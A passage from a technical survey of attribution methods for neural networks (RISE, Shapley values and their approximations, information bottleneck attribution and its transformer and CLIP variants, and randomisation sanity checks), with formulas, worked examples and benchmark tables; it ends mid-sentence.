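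RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) doesn't fit a formula. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with a probability of one half. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image with smooth edges, shift it by a random number of pixels, and multiply the image by the result. After N such masks M, the score of a pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] · N) · Σ f(image × M) · M(λ)

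where E[M] is the average mask value. If masks only kept or removed pixels completely, this would be the mean output over the copies that kept the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. A pixel that has no effect on the model would therefore score the average output over all copies instead of zero. RISE scores can rank pixels, but they do not add up to the output.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in order from highest score to lowest and measuring the area under the class probability curve, where lower is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and occlusion 0.142. But RISE used 8,000 copies of each image and LIME used 1,000, while occlusion has 441 positions with their 64-pixel window and 8-pixel steps. The test therefore doesn't show that RISE would do better with the same number of runs.

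### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. To apply them to a model, put the features in some order and start from the baseline. Switch the features on one by one, and credit each with the change in the output when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

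φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S runs over all subsets of the features other than i, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Within any one order, the changes add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so their averages do too. Shapley values therefore satisfy completeness for any function. The total includes any jumps in the output, which integrated gradients can miss.

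*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, occlusion gives each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley value of each symptom is +1, the average of its effect when added first (+5) and when added second (−3).

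"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" reports a user study in which people's own explanations agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME. This is evidence that Shapley values match how people divide credit, but it provides little evidence about whether they are faithful to a network.

### Three answers for the smaller of two numbers

The function min(x₁, x₂) outputs the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1 and the methods give:

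| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting either number to 0 lowers the minimum to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the numbers can be added. If x₁ goes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ is added, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order x₁ gets it, so each number averages one half. Integrated gradients again credit only the smaller number, x₁, because the gradient for x₂ is zero along the whole straight path.

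Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion can also be written with gradients. A feature's score is its value times the output's average slope as the feature rises from zero to that value, with all other features held at their actual values. For x₂, the path runs from (1, 0) to (1, 3). The slope is 1 for the first third and 0 after that, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Occlusion and integrated gradients disagree only because they take different routes between baseline and input.

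LIME's scores depend on how it weights the samples. If all four combinations of present and absent features have the same weight and nothing limits the coefficients, each feature gets 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. If the original has a weight of 1, the copies with one feature missing 0.5 and the empty copy 0.25, each feature gets 0.67. As σ shrinks further, both scores approach 1, the score occlusion gives.

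None of these methods depends on the architecture, but they still give different scores. Occlusion is a good choice for finding out what would happen if one feature disappeared. Shapley values or integrated gradients are better if the scores have to divide up the output, a property called completeness. Both methods have this property, so it isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

### How sampling cuts the cost

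With 256 patches there are 2²⁵⁶ subsets, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many to compute exact Shapley values. The practical limit is around 20 to 25 features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) computed exact values for a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, using 2¹⁸ = 262,144 evaluations per patient.

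Sampling makes larger inputs possible by averaging over some random orders instead of all of them. With 256 patches, one order takes 256 runs, not counting the run on the baseline, so 100 orders take about 25,600. The estimate has no systematic error, but halving the random error takes four times as many orders. The features also have to be fairly large. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 × 100 separate pixels would need 10,000 runs for a single order.

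KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, obtains Shapley values from the same kind of regression as LIME. It replaces LIME's weights with

weight = (N − 1) / [ C(N, s) · s · (N − s) ]

where s is the number of features present and C(N, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two has a weight of 1/8. The weights of the empty and full subsets are infinite, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. With these weights and all the subsets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice the software fits the formula to a sample of subsets.

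Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling feature orders, but they tested this on two decision trees. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross found that KernelSHAP did worse. They suspect that its assumption of linearity is the cause. That can't be the whole reason, because the version they used converges to the exact Shapley values on any model. The regression may need more samples when the images have 784 pixels.

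The time an explanation takes also depends on how long the model takes to run. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, but about ten minutes to explain Inception's prediction for one image. If the model is behind a web interface, the user may have to pay for each run. If the interface returns only a label, LIME can still work by counting the chosen class as 1 and any other as 0, but it then misses changes in the model's confidence that are too small to change the label.

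### Making it affordable for language models

A prompt can contain hundreds of words, and their effects often depend on each other. An interaction is an effect that features have only in combination. In the example of the minimum, neither number raises the output without the other, so the whole output comes from an interaction. Listing all possible interactions is feasible only for about 20 features or fewer.

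Kang, Butler and colleagues raised this to about 1,000 in *SPEX* (2025). They write the model's output on masked prompts as a sum of terms, one for each subset of features, and assume that only a few terms are large. They then use techniques from error-correcting codes to choose masks that reveal the large terms without testing every subset. On long prompts, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately. Because SPEX needs no access to the model's internals, they could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public.

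SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), from the same group, reduces this about tenfold by using a second regularity: when a large group of features interacts, its smaller subgroups usually have large terms too. The minimum shows the pattern. If s₁ and s₂ are +1 when a feature is absent and −1 when it is present, the output at (1, 3) is

1/4 − s₁/4 − s₂/4 + s₁s₂/4

so the term for the pair comes with a term for each feature. ProxySPEX fits a set of small decision trees to the outputs on masked prompts and reads the interactions from the trees, which are much cheaper to run than the language model.

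Both methods work with any architecture, but they rely on assumptions about the function the model computes. If a model's output depended on many unrelated interactions, a small sample of masked prompts would not be enough to find them.

### Faster Shapley methods need rules for layers

Some other methods need fewer runs of the model because they use its structure. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly for ensembles of decision trees, according to Sarpong and Commey, but it works only on trees. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP, which calculates Shapley values separately for each component of the network and combines them in a backward pass, as DeepLIFT does with its slopes.

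DeepSHAP needs a quick way to calculate the Shapley values of every component. Lundberg and Lee say this is possible for linear layers, max pooling and activation functions with a single input. When a function has a single input, that input's Shapley value is the whole change in the output, so DeepSHAP uses the same average slope as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Max pooling needs its own algorithm. For inputs of 5, 4 and 0 and a baseline of zeros, the maximum is 5 and the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the first two inputs split the first 4 equally and the largest input gets the remaining 1.

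Combining correct values for the components doesn't always give correct values for the network. For the earlier network x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes the minimum, DeepSHAP gives 1 and 0 at (1, 3) instead of the correct 1/2 and 1/2. If the network instead computes the minimum as −max(−x₁, −x₂) with a max-pooling layer, DeepSHAP gives 1/2 and 1/2. DeepSHAP therefore lacks implementation invariance, although the Shapley values it approximates have it.

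The SHAP software library requires a differentiable model for DeepSHAP. The library averages the scores over a set of background examples that serve as baselines, and its documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000. In a copy of the library's TensorFlow code on GitHub (*deep_tf.py*), a list assigns a function to each supported type of operation, and any other operation keeps its ordinary gradient. By default, the code checks whether the scores add up to the change in output. If they don't, the error message lists a rounding error or an operation that the code does not fully support as possible causes. In April 2024, users reported on GitHub that scores did not add up and that the software could not find an entry for one operation.

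Deep approximate Shapley propagation (DASP), the method of Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, replaces random subsets with probability distributions. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. Choose a subset size k and calculate the mean and variance of every weighted sum in the first layer over all subsets of that size.
2. Pass the means and variances through the network, treating each unit's value as normally distributed and independent of the others.
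3. Do this with and without the feature, and take the difference between the two mean outputs.
4. Repeat for other values of k and average the differences.

The number of evaluations DASP needs grows with the square of the number of features, so 256 features need on the order of 65,536. Testing only ten subset sizes would reduce this to about 2,560. In the experiments, sampling needed many more evaluations than DASP to reach the same accuracy, but DASP doesn't necessarily converge to the exact values.

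DASP's second step requires a formula for each type of layer, because applying a layer to its mean input doesn't always give its mean output. For example, if a weighted sum is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean output of a ReLU is about 0.4, but applying ReLU to the mean gives 0. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross provide formulas for linear layers, ReLU and max pooling. A network with GELU or attention would need additional formulas, so DASP depends on layer types, unlike Shapley values themselves.

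### Searching for the best mask

Methods that optimise a mask need the network's gradients but no layer-specific rules. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) look for the part of an image that best preserves the class score when everything else is blurred. They fix the area of the mask, for example at 10% of the image, and adjust its shape by following the gradient of the score. They then compare several areas and choose the smallest that keeps the score at or above its original value.

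The masks must be smooth, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that trick the network. An earlier version of the method balanced the score, the size of the mask and its smoothness, and the result depended on how much weight the user gave each. Fixing the mask's area removes this dependence. In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image.

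Fong and colleagues used 1,600 optimisation steps for each of six mask sizes, or 9,600 forward and backward passes per image. This takes at least as much computation as RISE. Because their method needs backward passes, it can't be used on random forests or most models behind an interface. The mask shows which region is enough to produce a high score, but not how much each part of it contributed.

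### A grey patch is also an input

All these methods assume that the model treats a replaced patch as missing information. But a grey square is unusual in a photograph, and the model may respond to the square itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier can label an oval piece of an image on a plain background as a "balloon". They use smooth masks partly because small changes to individual pixels can change the output greatly.

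A network's architecture affects how much its predictions change when parts of an image are removed. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues removed patches from photographs and compared a convolutional ResNet with a vision transformer. Blacking out patches often pushed the ResNet towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", even if the patches had little to do with the object. A vision transformer receives the image as a list of patches, so a user can leave some out instead of blacking them out, and its predictions changed much less. Occlusion and LIME use the same formulas for both networks, but their scores for the ResNet also include the effect of the black squares. Leaving patches out avoids this, but only works on a network that accepts an incomplete list.

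Correlated features cause a similar problem in data other than images. Sarpong and Commey point out that if two features always have the same value in the data, removing one creates a combination that never occurs. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values avoids such combinations by averaging over realistic values of the missing features, given the ones that are present. Estimating those values is difficult, so KernelSHAP usually treats the features as independent, which brings back the unrealistic combinations.

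Blurring avoids the sharp edges of a grey square, but it can leave too much information behind. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. When it does, the region's information has not really been removed, so the region's score is too low.

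## How does information bottleneck attribution avoid constraints on the network?

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) replaces part of a hidden layer's activations with noise to measure how little of the layer the network needs for its prediction. It resembles an optimised input mask, but it masks activations instead of pixels. Schulz and colleagues say that it supports any activation function and architecture, unlike several methods that modify the backward pass. IBA adds its noise in the forward pass, where noise can replace any list of numbers, and fits the mask with the ordinary gradient, so it needs no rule for ReLU, attention or any other operation. It does place other demands on the network, some of which limit the architectures it suits.

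### How noise limits information

Suppose a hidden unit has the activation R for some image, and that over many images its activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ. IBA replaces R with a mixture:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ

If λ is 1, the next layer receives the true activation. If λ is 0, it receives only noise of a typical size, which contains no information about the image.

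For values in between, IBA compares two distributions, that of Z for this image and that of pure noise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first is from the second. For two normal distributions it has an exact formula:

KL = −ln(1 − λ) + ½ · [(1 − λ)² + λ²u² − 1], where u = (R − μ)/σ

Take a unit with μ = 1, σ = 1 and R = 3, so that u = 2. With λ = 0.5, Z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives 0.693 + 0.125 = 0.818, and dividing by ln 2 converts this to 1.18 bits. Other values of λ give:

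| λ | Bits if R is at the mean | Bits if R is two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

The number grows without limit as λ approaches 1, and unusual activations cost more to pass on than typical ones.

The quantity that Schulz and colleagues want to limit is the mutual information between R and Z, which states how much Z reveals about R on average. Its definition compares Z for a given R with the distribution of Z over all images, P(Z). Nobody can calculate P(Z) exactly for a real network, so they substitute the noise distribution, Q(Z). Splitting the logarithm in the definition gives

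I[R, Z] = average of KL[P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z)] − KL[P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)]

The last term can't be negative, so the average on its own is an upper bound on the mutual information. For example, if R is normally distributed and λ is always 0.5, the mutual information is 0.5 bits and the bound is 0.64 bits.

The bound also treats the units as independent, so it counts the same information twice when two units always have the same activation. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing images and models. This is reasonable for comparing two images in the same layer of one network, but less so for comparing two networks, since one may have more redundant units than the other.

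IBA then looks for the mask that minimises

L = classification loss + β × information passed

Minimizing the information term always pushes λ down, because the term's slope, 1/(1 − λ) − (1 − λ) + λu², is positive whenever λ is above 0. Only the classification loss can keep a unit's λ above 0, and a larger β pushes more of the mask toward 0.

### One mask per image, or a network that predicts masks

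The Per-Sample version fits a new mask to each image. It starts with λ at about 0.993 for every activation, so the network behaves almost normally at first. It then takes ten optimisation steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise, for a total of 100 runs.

IBA scores each position by summing the bits over all its channels, then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. It also blurs the mask during fitting, because pooling and convolutions that move in steps of more than one pixel skip some positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the mask.

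The Readout version trains a second, small network on the whole training set to predict the mask from feature maps at several depths. Once trained, this network produces a map without further optimisation. But it depends on the shapes of the feature maps it reads, so each new architecture needs its own.

Schulz and colleagues recommend the Per-Sample version, which scored higher and needs only the mean and variance of each activation. Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, where they applied IBA to deepfake video detectors and found the Readout maps less clear and less consistent.

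### What zero bits guarantees

If a region scores zero bits and the network still predicts the right class with the mask in place, the information at that place in that layer was not necessary for the prediction. Few attribution methods provide a similar guarantee.

However, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, the network may still use the region when there is no noise. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog may be enough for the class "dog", so the mask can keep one and discard the other, although the network normally responds to both. Which one it keeps may depend on the random noise, so a second run could give a different map.

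The guarantee also holds only if the bottleneck preserves the network's prediction. In ResNet-50, a β of 1000/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer, removed all the information and reduced the probability of the correct class to 0. Every region then scored zero bits, even though some were clearly necessary for the prediction.

Finally, the guarantee concerns positions in a hidden layer, which are not the same as pixels. The last layer of a plain vision transformer is an extreme case. If the classifier reads only the class token, every patch in that layer scores zero bits and the map is empty, as with Grad-CAM, even though the class token has already collected information from the patches.

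The mask can also change the prediction it is supposed to explain. In a test on ResNet-50 with β = 10/k, the masks raised top-1 accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%. Schulz and colleagues fitted each mask to the correct class, so it could remove the evidence for other classes. For at least 22% of the images, the map therefore shows evidence that would have been enough for the correct answer, although the unmasked network gave a wrong one. The Readout network is not given the correct class, and its masks lowered accuracy to 66.0%.

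IBA can't show which regions counted against the class, because KL divergence is never negative. A region that the mask removes because it is harmful gets the same score as an irrelevant one.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, objects more broadly that adding a bottleneck after training tests the network under conditions it wasn't trained for. The noise has typical statistics, but a mixture of signal and noise often doesn't. At λ = 0.5, for example, mixing two independent quantities of equal variance halves the variance. Murphy instead trained small vision transformers with a bottleneck on every attention head. Accuracy ranged from 69.2% for a model with no attention to 78.2% for an ordinary one, and the models with bottlenecks fell in between. Training with bottlenecks answers the objection, but it requires a new model, so it can't be used to explain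 an existing one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give some direct evidence in *AttributionLab* that IBA finds the right regions. They set the weights of convolutional networks by hand so that they knew which pixels affected the output. One network counted the pixels of each colour and output the most common colour. IBA passed their test for pixels that supported the answer, and was more faithful than the other two smooth methods they compared, Grad-CAM and optimised input masks. They did not test transformers, and a hand-built network may be easier to explain than a trained one.

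### How general is the method?

The definition of IBA does not specify a layer type or activation function, but fitting the mask requires the layers above the bottleneck to be differentiable. If one of them rounds its activations, only the information term affects the mask, and it drives the mask to zero everywhere. Layers below the bottleneck can round or make discrete choices, which would cause problems for integrated gradients.

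IBA requires the user to change activations inside the network, and the original method needs data to estimate their mean and variance. Solopova and colleagues therefore overstate its applicability when they describe it as working on any black-box model without training data or internal parameters.

The activation function still matters in one way, although it doesn't appear in the formula. ReLU never outputs a negative number, but normally distributed noise can be negative. If a bottleneck comes directly after a ReLU and a unit has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noise values are below zero. The next layer receives these negative inputs, which never occurred in training. The code still runs and the bound remains valid, but the noise is a poorer substitute for a missing signal.

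The chosen layer must also preserve location, or the user can't turn its scores into a map. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) argues that enlarging a hidden map to the size of the image is valid only for convolutional networks whose feature maps preserve positions in the image. Its method, InputIBA, adds a second bottleneck at the input, which passes only the features that correspond to the useful hidden ones. This gives a map at the input's full resolution, but the user needs a model of the input distribution as well as statistics for one layer.

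There is no general rule for choosing the layer or β. Schulz and colleagues searched for good settings and chose different layers for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Solopova and colleagues tried five positions in one of their networks and chose the one whose maps looked most informative. They later compared the maps with regions that people marked as signs of a deepfake. For 63% of the videos, the maps from that same network included the region that people chose most often. A layer chosen for readable maps may have an advantage in such a comparison, and the comparison is weak evidence of what the network uses.

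IBA also lacks implementation invariance. If someone duplicates a hidden unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, IBA counts the unit's information twice and the independent noise in the two copies partly averages out, so the best mask can change.

### The tests from 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Their degradation test, like the earlier blurring test for LRP, measured the gap between covering the least relevant and the most relevant tiles first. In the bounding-box test, they took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the box around the object contains, and measured the share that lay inside it. Higher is better in both tests, and the tiles here are 8 × 8 pixels:

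| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Boxes, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA Per-Sample, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA Readout | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| LRP, z-plus | – | 0.471 | – | 0.397 |
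| LRP with ε = 5 | – | 0.462 | – | 0.441 |
| PatternAttribution | – | 0.440 | – | 0.404 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The Per-Sample version beat every other method in these four columns. With larger tiles on ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.577 and the best version of IBA scored 0.573.

The bounding-box result is more convincing than the degradation result. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score but used the recommended settings for the other methods, so the search alone could explain IBA's small lead in the degradation test. IBA's lead in the bounding-box test is much larger, at 0.152, and the search did not optimize for that test. However, the bounding-box test gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, even if the network relies on only part of it.

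The dashes in the table show the practical advantage of a method without layer rules. PatternAttribution, which adapts relevance propagation by estimating from data which part of each unit's input is signal, has no ResNet-50 results because, as with LRP, the code did not support skip connections. IBA needed no extra code for them. Newer LRP implementations also handle skip connections, but without the missing results we can't tell which method would have done better on ResNet-50.

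### Text and vision transformers

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT with hardly any change. BERT has one vector per token in every layer, so they summed the information over each vector to score its token. They then removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.229 with IBA, 0.090 with integrated gradients and 0.038 with LIME. IBA also did best on two collections of sentence pairs, but on news articles the probability fell by only 0.029 with IBA, compared with 0.036 with integrated gradients.

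The scores depended on which layer the bottleneck followed. On film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 worked best, and Jiang and colleagues used layer 9 for the main comparison. By layer 9, attention has mixed information from other words into each vector, so a high score for a token doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. The removal test suggests that the vectors still correspond to their own words well enough to rank them usefully.

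Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found the same dependence in image models. In one photograph, a bottleneck in one layer highlighted a barrel, while bottlenecks in two later layers highlighted the top and the bottom of some wheels. When they recorded which layer gave the best map for each image, no layer stood out.

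Their method, CoIBA, uses one mask for several layers, such as layers 4 to 12 of a 12-layer vision transformer. Each patch has a single λ for all its channels in all those layers. The mask's effect compounds because it is applied at every layer. If the layers passed the signal on unchanged, a λ of 0.9 applied nine times would leave only 39% of it. To avoid choosing a β for every layer, CoIBA penalises only the information that passes the first bottleneck, on the argument that later ones can't let more through.

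The table gives each method's deletion score, where lower is better, followed by its insertion score, where higher is better.

| Network | IBA | Best other method | CoIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 17.2 / 59.1 | 15.8 / 60.4 | 13.0 / 62.6 |
| DeiT-B | 14.0 / 50.2 | 13.7 / 50.5 | 11.8 / 54.0 |
| Swin-B | 18.0 / 52.8 | 23.7 / 50.4 | 17.1 / 54.8 |

The Swin result is good evidence for the original claim of generality. IBA predates Swin, yet it worked there without modification and beat both of the other methods with reported scores. CoIBA did better on all three networks. Users of CoIBA still have to choose where the range of layers starts and ends, but adding more layers consistently improved the results.

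### Models that match images with text

CLIP outputs the similarity between an image's vector and a caption's rather than a class label. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) therefore replaces the classification loss with this similarity. To explain the image, its method, M2IB, looks for the least information in the image encoder that keeps the image's vector close to the caption's. To explain the caption, it does the same with the text encoder, keeping the caption's vector close to the image's. M2IB also compares the activations with a standard normal distribution instead of measured statistics, so it doesn't need a sample of data to estimate them.

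Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object to the randomness of such methods, their dependence on β and their lack of negative scores. Given a picture of a dog and a cat, M2IB still highlighted the cat's face when the subject was the dog. Their method, NIB, scales all the activations z in a layer by the same λ and lets the noise shrink to nothing. A position's score is

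A = Σ z × ∫₀¹ (gradient of the similarity at λz) dλ

where the sum runs over the position's channels. This is integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer, with a baseline of zeros. It solves all three problems, but there is no longer a bottleneck. Without noise, halving every activation loses no information, because the next layer could simply double them. NIB's scores therefore have no meaning in bits, and the guarantee for regions with a score of zero no longer applies.

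The choice of layer still matters too. On ImageNet, moving NIB from layer 9 to layer 3 improved its image maps but made its text maps much worse. A more accurate integral did not help the text maps. On Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images from the web, going from 5 to 20 integration steps raised the confidence drop for text from 0.21 to 0.47. This is how much the similarity falls when only the highlighted parts remain, so lower is better.

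*TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) addresses captions that don't fit their images, which are common in web data. M2IB looks for evidence of a match in every image-caption pair, so it highlights something even when there is no match. TIB trains a small additional network to estimate how unreliable each pair is. For less reliable pairs, it gives the similarity less weight and adds more noise to the layer, which suppresses the map.

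On images with known object locations, TIB's maps overlapped the correct region by 16.3% when captions were accurate, compared with 14.2% for M2IB and 12.0% for NIB. When Huang and colleagues altered the captions to be wrong, the overlap fell to 11.8%, 8.7% and 7.1%, respectively. TIB did best in both cases, but its overlap was still low.

The two most recent comparisons disagree about the older methods. On Conceptual Captions, they report these confidence drops:

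| Map and source | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, Zhu and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.94 | – |
| Image, Huang and colleagues | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Text, Zhu and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.27 | – |
| Text, Huang and colleagues | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that NIB outperformed M2IB on images. On text, Zhu and colleagues found that NIB was far better, while Huang and colleagues found that M2IB beat both newer methods. Different samples or settings could explain the disagreement. Until someone finds the cause, the text results are too inconsistent to show which version is best.

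## How do the methods compare on the same networks?

Because attribution has no ground truth in trained networks, researchers compare the methods with indirect tests. They randomise the network's parameters, remove features in order of attribution, check whether high scores fall on the labelled object, or compare the scores with Shapley values. The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the test. Guided backpropagation, for example, does badly on the randomisation test but beats the plain gradient when researchers remove parts of the image.

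### How each test can mislead

A randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. If a method's map hardly changes, the method can't be explaining what the network learned. A large change proves much less, because the map from a method that returned random noise would also change completely.

Removal tests delete the highest-scoring pixels, or insert them into a blank image, and record how fast the output changes. As with occlusion, the output may change because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in their networks with hand-set weights. They ranked attribution methods by each test and by how well they matched the known right answer. For insertion, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.42 if the network ignored unfamiliar colours, but only 0.02 if it reacted to them unpredictably, as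 a trained network might. For deletion, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

Retraining the network on altered images would bring them into its training distribution, but Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that each attribution method then explains a different network, and that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class.

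Localisation tests assume that the network uses the object, though it may use the background. The images can also make it too easy to score well. Nishankar and colleagues tested a blob fixed at the centre of every image, which depends on neither the image nor the network. It scored better than every real method on two localisation measures, average precision and overlap with the object.

Shapley values are a more principled standard, but they depend on the baseline and on how the user divides the image into segments. Estimating them also requires many altered images, so they share the main problem of removal tests.

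### Maps that survive randomisation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the weights of networks layer by layer, starting at the output. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. They also trained networks to memorise over 95% of a set of shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were unrelated to its shape.

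For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the absolute values still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the image. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. Someone who looks only at absolute values could therefore mistake a randomised network's map for a real explanation.

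*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains the result for guided backpropagation. Starting from a random three-layer convolutional network, the paper shows that guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks partly reconstruct the input image because of the extra ReLU in the backward pass and the local connections of convolutional layers. This also explains why the maps for "cat" and "dog" looked nearly identical in the earlier example.

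In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when early layers changed. After they fixed it, the maps still barely changed when the later layers did. Maps from deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, PatternAttribution and LRP with the z-plus or the usual alpha-beta rule were similarly insensitive to the later layers on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

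DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward pass whose maps reacted to randomisation, apart from LRP-0, which equals gradient times input in such networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that DeepLIFT's maps react to randomisation in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*.

### Why z-plus loses the class

Suppose every layer has two units, A and B. Under z-plus, A passes 80% of its relevance to the A below it and 20% to the B below it, while B passes on 40% and 60%. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance at A, and one of "dog" starts with all of it at B. The shares at A and B then develop as follows:

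| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 80%, 20% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 72%, 28% | 56%, 44% |
| 4 | 67.5%, 32.5% | 65.0%, 35.0% |
| 10 | 66.7%, 33.3% | 66.7%, 33.3% |

The difference shrinks by 60% at each layer, so after ten layers the user gets practically the same map for either class.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Each layer's z-plus rule is a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass multiplies these matrices together. If the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, their product converges to a matrix of rank one:

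C = cγᵀ, so Cv = (γᵀv) · c for any starting vector v

The result is always the map c multiplied by a number. Software usually rescales the map before displaying it, so the number can change at most the sign of the displayed map.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so convergence is only approximate. To measure it, researchers sent pairs of random vectors backward from the top of the network and compared the results. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

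The network's structure affects the speed of convergence. Fully connected layers mix all their units and converge quickly, while 1 × 1 convolutions mix channels only within each position. The last stage of ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions connect them all.

Negative entries can prevent convergence. If A passed on 200% and −100% and B passed on −100% and 200%, the two maps after two layers would be (500%, −400%) and (−400%, 500%), which are still distinct. The growth in these numbers may also explain why signed maps are often noisy. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but mixes them at every linear layer, where a negative weight reverses the sign. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, since the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 has them and still converged.

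A common compromise uses LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and a positive rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this let the later layers change which regions were bright, but not the details highlighted within them. On ResNet-50, the compromise did not solve the problem.

### The case against the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization. Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the question.

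Their first objection is that noise gets the best score. SSIM, the usual measure of similarity between two maps, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

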